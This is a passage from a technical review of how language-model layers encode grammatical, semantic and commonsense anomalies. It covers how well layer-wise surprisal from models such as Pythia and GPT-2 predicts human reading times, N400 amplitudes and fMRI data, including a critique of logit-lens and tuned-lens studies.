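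He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, extended the method to meaning with 49,340 pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". They tested six models, the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To correct for what a classifier could learn without any help from the model, they also trained it on random vectors, one for each sentence, and adjusted the score:

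corrected score = score × (1 + (0.5 − score on random vectors) ÷ 0.5)

A classifier that scores 0.9 on the model's vectors and 0.6 on random ones gets a corrected score of 0.72. In all six models, classifiers scored higher on grammar than on meaning, and they generally came close to their best score at a later layer for meaning than for grammar. The result covers knowledge of which things have which properties, but not unlikely events.

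Meaning also emerges later than grammar in sentences without errors. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 using two kinds of sentence pairs. Some pairs shared a grammatical pattern but not a meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Others were paraphrases. The researchers measured whether sentences had matching neighbours in the two sets of vectors, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the last tokens' vectors were kept in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Removing the part of each vector that a sentence shares with its translations made paraphrases less similar but barely affected pairs with the same grammar.

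### Unlikely events in the middle layers

Classifiers also detect commonsense information that Gaussian surprisal misses. Kauf and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer of five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to tell plausible from implausible events. For impossible events, such as the laptop buying the teacher, accuracy was near perfect in the late layers and sometimes in the middle ones. For unlikely events, such as the boy tutoring the nanny, accuracy generally rose above chance at later layers and stayed lower than for impossible events.

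A classifier trained on impossible events did worse on unlikely ones, so it had partly learned something specific to impossible events, perhaps that objects cannot buy people. A classifier trained on active sentences scored below chance on passive ones in the early layers, probably because it had learned which position each kind of noun occupies, and the passive reverses those positions.

These results differ from Li's because a classifier trained on labelled examples can use any property of the vectors that separates the classes, whereas Gaussian surprisal measures only how unusual a vector is compared with those from ordinary text. RoBERTa's middle layers could therefore contain information about plausibility even if the vectors of implausible sentences are no more unusual than those of plausible ones.

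*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday"). Li and colleagues call the last kind a semantic anomaly. For each pair of categories, Lepori, Hu and colleagues took each sentence's vector at the final full stop, subtracted one category's vectors from the other's, and averaged the differences to get what they call a modal difference vector. To classify two new sentences, they checked which one's vector points further in that direction.

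In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the inconceivable sentences became distinguishable from the others in the earliest layers. Probable events became distinguishable from impossible ones next, then from improbable ones, and improbable events became distinguishable from impossible ones last. The distinctions emerged in the same order during training and with increasing model size. This extends Li's ordering to commonsense anomalies, which do become detectable, but in later layers than semantic ones.

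On sentences from other experiments, the difference vectors classified events at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and often much better. This held even for pairs in which an improbable but possible word competes with an impossible, related one, such as scientific research funded by a "traveler" or a "microscope". Michaelov and colleagues had found that output probabilities did worse than chance on such pairs. Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table shows predictions from Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

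| "Someone is about to …" | People who said it was possible | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison somewhat favours the difference vectors, because the prediction used three of them but only one probability. Still, sentence probability hardly distinguishes cleaning a cloud from cleaning a road. In models below 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors did worse, and probabilities better separated probable from inconceivable events. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, so Lepori's results do not show that its layers contain the same distinctions.

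### Information that the model may not use

A classifier can find information in a layer even when that information has no effect on the model's output. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained classifiers to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the vectors of 32 models. The classifiers' success did not predict how often a model favoured the acceptable sentence in BLiMP. The one exception was pronoun agreement ("themselves" and "herself"), but Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this link is meaningful, because the success of a control classifier that had learned nothing about grammar also predicted scores on one set of BLiMP tasks.

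A model's layers may also contain more information about grammar than its output does. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's vectors separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probability did. The two measures correlated only moderately, so the classifiers were not just recovering the probabilities.

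To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and observe the effect. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features from a large learned set. They switched off the features that were most active in BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences. A true error detector should pass three tests: switching it off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical ones unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

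Hardy and Padó tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on 13 kinds of grammatical rule. For most rules, the features passed the first of three tests but usually failed at least one of the other two. They passed all three with statistically significant results for only one rule in one model, GPT-2. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features mostly reflect a sentence's general fluency rather than specific errors.

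This weakens the case that models process different anomalies through separate mechanisms, at least in the form of dedicated error features, although Hardy and Padó did not test commonsense anomalies. They suggest that the autoencoders may have missed the relevant features, or that the features may be spread over several layers. If the features are spread out, no single layer would detect an error on its own, even if a classifier or a surprisal gap first reveals the error at a particular layer.

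## Surprisal read from each layer and fitted to human data

The layer-by-layer studies of anomalies compared odd sentences with normal ones and used no recordings of human readers. Researchers can also calculate a word's surprisal at every layer of a model and test how well each layer's surprisal predicts reading times and N400s. They began doing this because larger models predict text better and their surprisal fits the N400 better, yet it fits reading times worse.

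### Why larger models fit reading times worse

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...*, tested eight sizes of Pythia, using copies saved throughout each model's training. The fit between surprisal and reading times improved until a model had trained on about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the 300 billion in the full training run, and then got worse with more training.

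Rare words seem to explain why surprisal from larger models fits human data less well. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, summarise earlier work showing that larger models give lower surprisal to nouns and adjectives, and are especially good at predicting rare words. Readers still slow down at those words. For example, a small model might give "sextant" in a story about a voyage 14 bits of surprisal, and a large one trained on thousands of sea stories only 4. If a reader lingers on the word, the large model's surprisal would underestimate the reading time.

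Memorized test passages would produce a similar error, but *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) searched two collections of training text for passages from the reading experiments and concluded that leakage does not explain the earlier findings. Overconfidence explains only part of the problem. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* found that flattening the models' probabilities narrowed the gap between small and large models but did not close it, and that the gap came mainly from rare content words. The type of network does not seem to matter, since *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) found that newer recurrent networks match transformers at predicting human measures.

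### The opposite result for the N400

*Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, also published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026, tests both measures with the same models. Michaelov and Bergen used checkpoints from throughout the training of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted surprisal to N400s from nine published studies and to reading times from four datasets, then tested how the fit changed with training and model size.

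| | First 2 billion tokens | More training after that | Larger models after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading times | Fit improves (χ² = 10.2, p = .030) | Fit worsens (χ² = 10.2, p = .030) | Fit worsens (χ² = 11.2, p = .025) |
| N400 | Poor fit, no change | Fit improves (χ² = 24.0, p = .0001) | Fit improves (χ² = 24.3, p < .0001) |

The evidence for the N400 is much stronger than that for reading times, which only just passes the usual threshold. Michaelov and Bergen also compared the models' progress on standard language benchmarks. Simple next-word prediction improved most during the first two billion tokens of training, and afterwards the models became better at producing text that makes sense. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics and the N400 reflects meaning. An earlier comparison of 43 transformers, *The more human-like the language model*, found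 the best fits to the N400 from OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters.

### Word pairs and reading times

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, test the idea that reading times follow surface statistics. They calculated n-gram surprisal from six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens, and correlated it with eye-tracking data from 470 people who read the passages of the Provo Corpus. Surprisal based on a word's frequency alone, or on the previous word (a bigram), correlated best with reading times. Each additional word of context lowered the correlation.

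They then followed the Pythia models through training. The models' surprisal fitted reading times best at about the point in training when it most resembled n-gram surprisal. Across models and training stages, its resemblance to bigram surprisal and its fit to first-pass reading times correlated at .99. The results were much the same for two other model families and for a second corpus, in which 14 people read a novel.

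Michaelov and Levy explain this by timing. The eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the movement. If a reader spends 250 milliseconds on each of two words and 40 moving between them, preparation to leave the second word must begin about 430 milliseconds after the eyes reach the first (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450). The N400 to the first word is still under way then, so a full interpretation of that word can hardly have shaped the expectation for the second. A prediction based on recognizing the first word could be ready in time.

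The argument is plausible, but the correlations support it less strongly than .99 suggests. Fit to reading times and resemblance to bigrams both rise and fall during training, so any other property that peaks at the same stage would also correlate with fit. Michaelov and Levy also report plain correlations, whereas most surprisal studies first control for word length and frequency. Short, common words take little time to read, which alone could favour the simplest statistics. At their best, the neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than the n-grams did, so n-grams cannot be the whole explanation. Oh and Linzen (2026) accept that n-gram models predict reading times well but consider them too impoverished to describe human prediction.

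### Brain scans

Lin and Schuler used surprisal from 17 models in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families to predict activity in the brain's language areas, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. One dataset came from 78 people listening to stories, the other from two groups, of eight and six people, who read short passages. Larger models fitted worse on both (p < .01 and p < .05), which is evidence against the idea that larger models fit brain responses better and behaviour worse.

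The stories provide the better evidence. For the passages, Lin and Schuler used the surprisal of each sentence's last word to predict the response to the whole sentence, and the trend was no longer significant when they averaged over readers. For the stories, they allowed for the delay in blood flow by spreading each word's surprisal over time with a formula that, as printed, peaks less than a second after the word, although blood flow takes about five seconds to peak. However, larger models also fitted worse when they instead paired each scan with the word heard about four seconds earlier.

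Earlier studies that predicted brain scans from a model's vectors found the opposite effect of model size. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a regression more predictors, so those studies do not contradict the result for surprisal.

The fMRI result suggests that the effect of model size may depend on the kind of text as much as on whether researchers measure brains or behaviour. The reading times and the scans come from continuous stories and passages, while the nine N400 studies mostly used sentences written for experiments, in which one word is either expected or not.

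### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Nearly all research comparing surprisal with human data takes surprisal from a model's last layer. But in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) suspect that a large model's earlier layers contain probabilities closer to people's expectations.

They extract these probabilities with the logit lens:

p(w | preceding words, layer l) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h))[w]

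h is the vector that layer l outputs for the token just before w. LayerNorm rescales it, as the model does before its output step. W is the model's output matrix, and multiplying the rescaled vector by it gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, and [w] picks out the probability of w. The formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities at the last layer, and at an earlier layer it gives the probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

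An early layer may arrange information differently from the last one, and the output table will then misread it. Pythia's early layers produced strings of brackets under the logit lens, for example. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

p(w | preceding words, layer l) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(A h + b))[w]

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Researchers train them on ordinary text so that the corrected probabilities match those of the last layer as closely as possible. This training uses no human data. It makes early layers readable, but it also pulls every layer's probabilities towards the model's final answer.

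### Thirty models and seventeen sets of measurements

The published paper covers 30 autoregressive models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 14 million to 72 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. Its preprint covered 21 models and did not include Qwen or Llama. Tuned lenses were available for only 14 models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters.

The human data consist of 17 sets of measurements, of four kinds:

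- Self-paced reading times, for which people press a key to see each word.
- First-pass gaze durations, from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it.
- Response times in the Maze task, in which people build up a sentence by choosing the plausible next word from two candidates.
- N400 amplitudes.

For each set, Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the measurement from the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, and from the surprisal of those two earlier words. They then added the surprisal of the word itself, as read from one layer, and calculated how much the fit improved:

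gain in log-likelihood = (n ÷ 2) × ln(unexplained variance without surprisal ÷ unexplained variance with surprisal)

Here n is the number of words. The paper reports gains multiplied by 1,000, and these must be averages per word, because even a random predictor raises the total by about 0.5. A reported gain of 37 means that surprisal explains about 7% of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained, while a gain of 0.3 means that it explains less than 0.1%.

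Kuribayashi and colleagues claim that surprisal from a model's last layer is often not the best fit to human data. They claim that early layers better fit fast measures such as gaze durations, while later layers better fit slower ones such as the N400 and Maze times. They also claim that when each model's best layer is used, larger models fit human data at least as well as smaller ones, except on Maze times for one corpus.

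The evidence for the first claim is good for reading times. On the Natural Stories Corpus, with the corrected reading times that its maintainers released in 2025, the average gain for self-paced reading fell from 9.9 in the first fifth of the layers to 2.7 in the last fifth. For the same 14 models, the tuned-lens gain in the first fifth was 16.9 in the preprint, before the correction, and 8.9 in the published paper, so about half of the earlier gain apparently came from reading times attached to the wrong words.

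### Which layers fit the N400

The claim about the N400 is much less secure. Eight of the 17 sets are N400 recordings. UCL is Frank and colleagues' recording of people reading 205 sentences from novels. ZuCo combines EEG with eye tracking from the same readers. Another set comes from Michaelov and colleagues' experiment with sentences like "It's hard to admit when one is wrong". The other five come from experiments by Kara Federmeier and various colleagues.

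| N400 data | Logit lens: first fifth / last fifth | Logit lens: best fifth | Tuned lens: first fifth / last fifth | Tuned lens: best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | 56.86 / 22.58 | First | 11.31 / 37.11 | Last |
| ZuCo | 0.07 / 0.16 | Fourth (0.18) | 0.20 / 0.18 | Third (0.34) |
| "Hard to admit" | 0.88 / 0.91 | Third (1.91) | 0.95 / 0.99 | Third (1.70) |
| Federmeier, 2007 | 0.77 / 25.80 | Last | 1.49 / 28.71 | Last |
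| Federmeier, 2012 | 0.35 / 0.12 | First | 0.51 / 0.11 | First |
| Federmeier, 2019 | 0.18 / 0.17 | Fourth (0.25) | 0.11 / 0.33 | Fourth (0.36) |
| Federmeier, 2022, with Szewczyk | 0.11 / 1.40 | Last | 0.16 / 1.42 | Last |
| Federmeier, 2022, with Szewczyk and Mech | 1.21 / 8.04 | Last | 2.12 / 8.93 | Last |

The last fifth of the layers fits the human data best in three of the eight sets with the logit lens and in four with the tuned lens. In the other sets, the fit peaks at the start, in the middle or in the fourth fifth, and in three of them the gains are so small that the location of the peak may be noise. By the usual test, a gain of 0.36 is significant only if the set contains more than about 5,000 independent data points.

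Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested the pattern with a regression over 23,154 combinations of dataset, model, lens and layer, and found that the fit to the N400 changes with depth differently from the fit to self-paced reading times (p < .001). According to the regression's coefficients, the gain from the first layer to the last falls by about 8 for self-paced reading and 11 for gaze durations, and rises by about 52 for Maze times but only 2.4 for the N400. The N400 therefore differs from the reading measures mainly in having almost no trend, and only Maze times clearly fit better at late layers. The p-value overstates the evidence, because neighbouring layers, and models of the same family, produce similar scores on the same 17 sets.

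In the UCL data, the first fifth of layers fits best with the logit lens (56.86, or 57.45 in the preprint), while the last fifth fits best with the tuned lens (37.11). The published logit-lens results and the tuned-lens results come from different sets of models, but that cannot explain the difference, because the first fifth also fit best with the logit lens in the preprint. Adding Qwen and Llama in the published version did lower the average gain in the last fifth, from 32.26 to 22.58.

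The logit lens's success in the early layers may have little to do with prediction. An untranslated early vector can produce "surprisals" that mostly reflect the type of the next word, such as whether it is a common function word like "of" or a noun. Frank and colleagues had found that part of the link between surprisal and the N400 in these recordings came from that contrast. Consistent with this, when Kuribayashi and colleagues kept only words at the end of a clause or sentence, which are mostly content words, the logit lens's gain in the first fifth of layers shrank from 56.86 to 3.58, and the last fifth became the best with both lenses. The gain also ignores direction, so a layer whose surprisal fell as the N400 grew would score as well as one whose surprisal rose.

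*EEGym*, a student project at MIT by Hutchinson, Baek and Cy, also found that surprisal from the final and mid-to-late layers predicted the N400 best, using about 46,000 trials from three laboratories. But in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* (2023), which used the UCL sentences, de Varda, Marelli and Amenta found that people's ratings of each word's predictability best predicted both the EEG signal and reading times, after accounting for effects of the preceding words.

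### Choosing the best layer afterwards

To compare models of different sizes, Kuribayashi and colleagues fit every layer to the human data and keep the one with the highest gain. This favours larger models, because they have more layers to choose from. If the layers' scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 6 would lie on average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 80 would lie 2.4 above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller, but it still favours larger models. The evidence that larger models fit better is a positive correlation between size and best-layer gain, averaged over 34 combinations of dataset and lens (p < .05). Choosing layers this way would raise that correlation.

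For models with at least about a billion parameters, Kuribayashi and colleagues counted how many layers beat the best last-layer score in the same model family. The share was typically around 80% on five sets of reading data, so good fits are not limited to a few lucky layers. The Dundee Corpus had some exceptions, where no layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and only 10% of the layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen beat that score. The count shows that final layers are a poor choice for reading times, but it does not show that a large model's middle layers fit better than a small model's, and it does not cover the N400.

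The comparison across languages has a similar weakness. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested five multilingual models on gaze durations in ten languages and report that the best layer beat the last layer in 43 of 50 cases. The best layer can never do worse than the last, since the last is one of the candidates, so the last layer was the best in the other seven cases. Larger models still fitted worse in some languages.

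Choosing the layer on one half of the data and testing it on the other would remove most of this bias. Frank and colleagues used such a split to choose among their measures. But a layer chosen on one experiment might not work for another. With the logit lens, the earliest layers fit the UCL recordings best, while the latest layers fit Federmeier's 2007 experiment best.

Where a large model's early layers do fit reading times, it may be because they resemble a much simpler model. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each layer's surprisal with that of a bigram model and of the 66-billion-parameter OPT. Early layers were closer to the bigram model and late ones to OPT. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, more human-like models. Given Michaelov and Levy's results, the early layers may fit reading times for the same reason bigrams do, and a researcher could get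 that fit without the other 70 layers.

On the Dundee Corpus, switching from the last layer to the best one reduced errors mostly on long words. Long words tend to be rare, and according to the preprint, frequency had a clear effect only when the analysis left out length. This fits the idea that a large model's final layer predicts rare words too well.

### Whether depth can stand for time

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that layers correspond to stages of human processing. The eyes leave a word after about 200 milliseconds, and the N400 peaks at about 400, so an early layer should match eye movements and a later layer the N400. They also mention two other explanations. The Maze task may make people use more of the context, as later layers do. Readers' difficulty with a word also often carries over to the next one, so reading times may capture only the early part of processing, whereas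 Maze times capture nearly all of it. Cloze completions, which have no time limit, agreed best with the last layer in the three models that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tested. This result is consistent with all three explanations.

Other measurements for the UCL sentences, whose gaze and EEG data came from separate experiments, do not follow the predicted order. The preprint reports them for 21 models with the logit lens and 14 with the tuned lens:

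| Measure | Logit lens: first fifth / last fifth | Tuned lens: first fifth / last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass gaze duration | 22.62 / 5.02 | 16.28 / 5.57 |
| Second-pass gaze duration | 241.76 / 3.97 | 68.43 / 3.87 |
| N400 (300–500 ms) | 57.45 / 32.26 | 11.31 / 37.11 |
| P600 (500–700 ms) | 69.52 / 7.39 | 17.70 / 11.36 |
| Later positive wave (600–700 ms) | 60.47 / 1.56 | 25.38 / 1.61 |

With both lenses, the P600 and the later positive wave fit the first fifth of the layers best, although they should fit the deepest layers if depth corresponded to time. Rereading a word comes later than the first look at it, yet it also fits the earliest layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel between fast and slow responses and early and late layers does not extend to these measures. The results also conflict with Krieger and colleagues' suggestion that earlier layers might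 correspond to the N400 and later ones to the P600. With the tuned lens, the N400 fits later layers than the P600 does, although these sentences, unlike the German ones, were not written to separate the two responses.

Early layers do not always fit gaze durations best either. For filler sentences from a reading experiment, the last fifth of the layers fitted gaze durations best with both lenses. In the preprint's results for the ten languages that the published paper kept, the fourth or last fifth fitted best in nine, including English, and the first fifth fitted best only in Russian. Multilingual models may distort this comparison, since their middle layers appear to process every language in a form close to English.

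ZuCo offers the fairest comparison of gaze durations with the N400, because researchers recorded both from the same people reading the same sentences. Surprisal from the first two fifths of the layers fitted gaze durations best, and surprisal from the third or fourth fifth fitted the N400 best, as the theory predicts. But the gains in fit were below 0.4 for the N400, compared with 38 for gaze durations, so the evidence for where the N400 fit peaks is very weak.

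Another problem is that the lens computes a layer's surprisal for a word from the vector of the previous word, before the new word arrives. Gaze duration and the N400 are responses to the new word. An early layer therefore cannot represent the first 200 milliseconds of reading that word, though it might represent an expectation that the reader has not finished forming. Michaelov and Levy's argument about eye movements makes sense if early layers represent such unfinished expectations, because a reader who moves on quickly has had little time to use the context.

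On that interpretation, depth would represent the time available before a word rather than the time that passes after it. Researchers could test this by showing the same sentences at different speeds and checking whether faster presentation shifts the best fit towards earlier layers. They could start with Ito and colleagues' sentences, in which "hook" benefited from its resemblance to "book" only at the slower speed.
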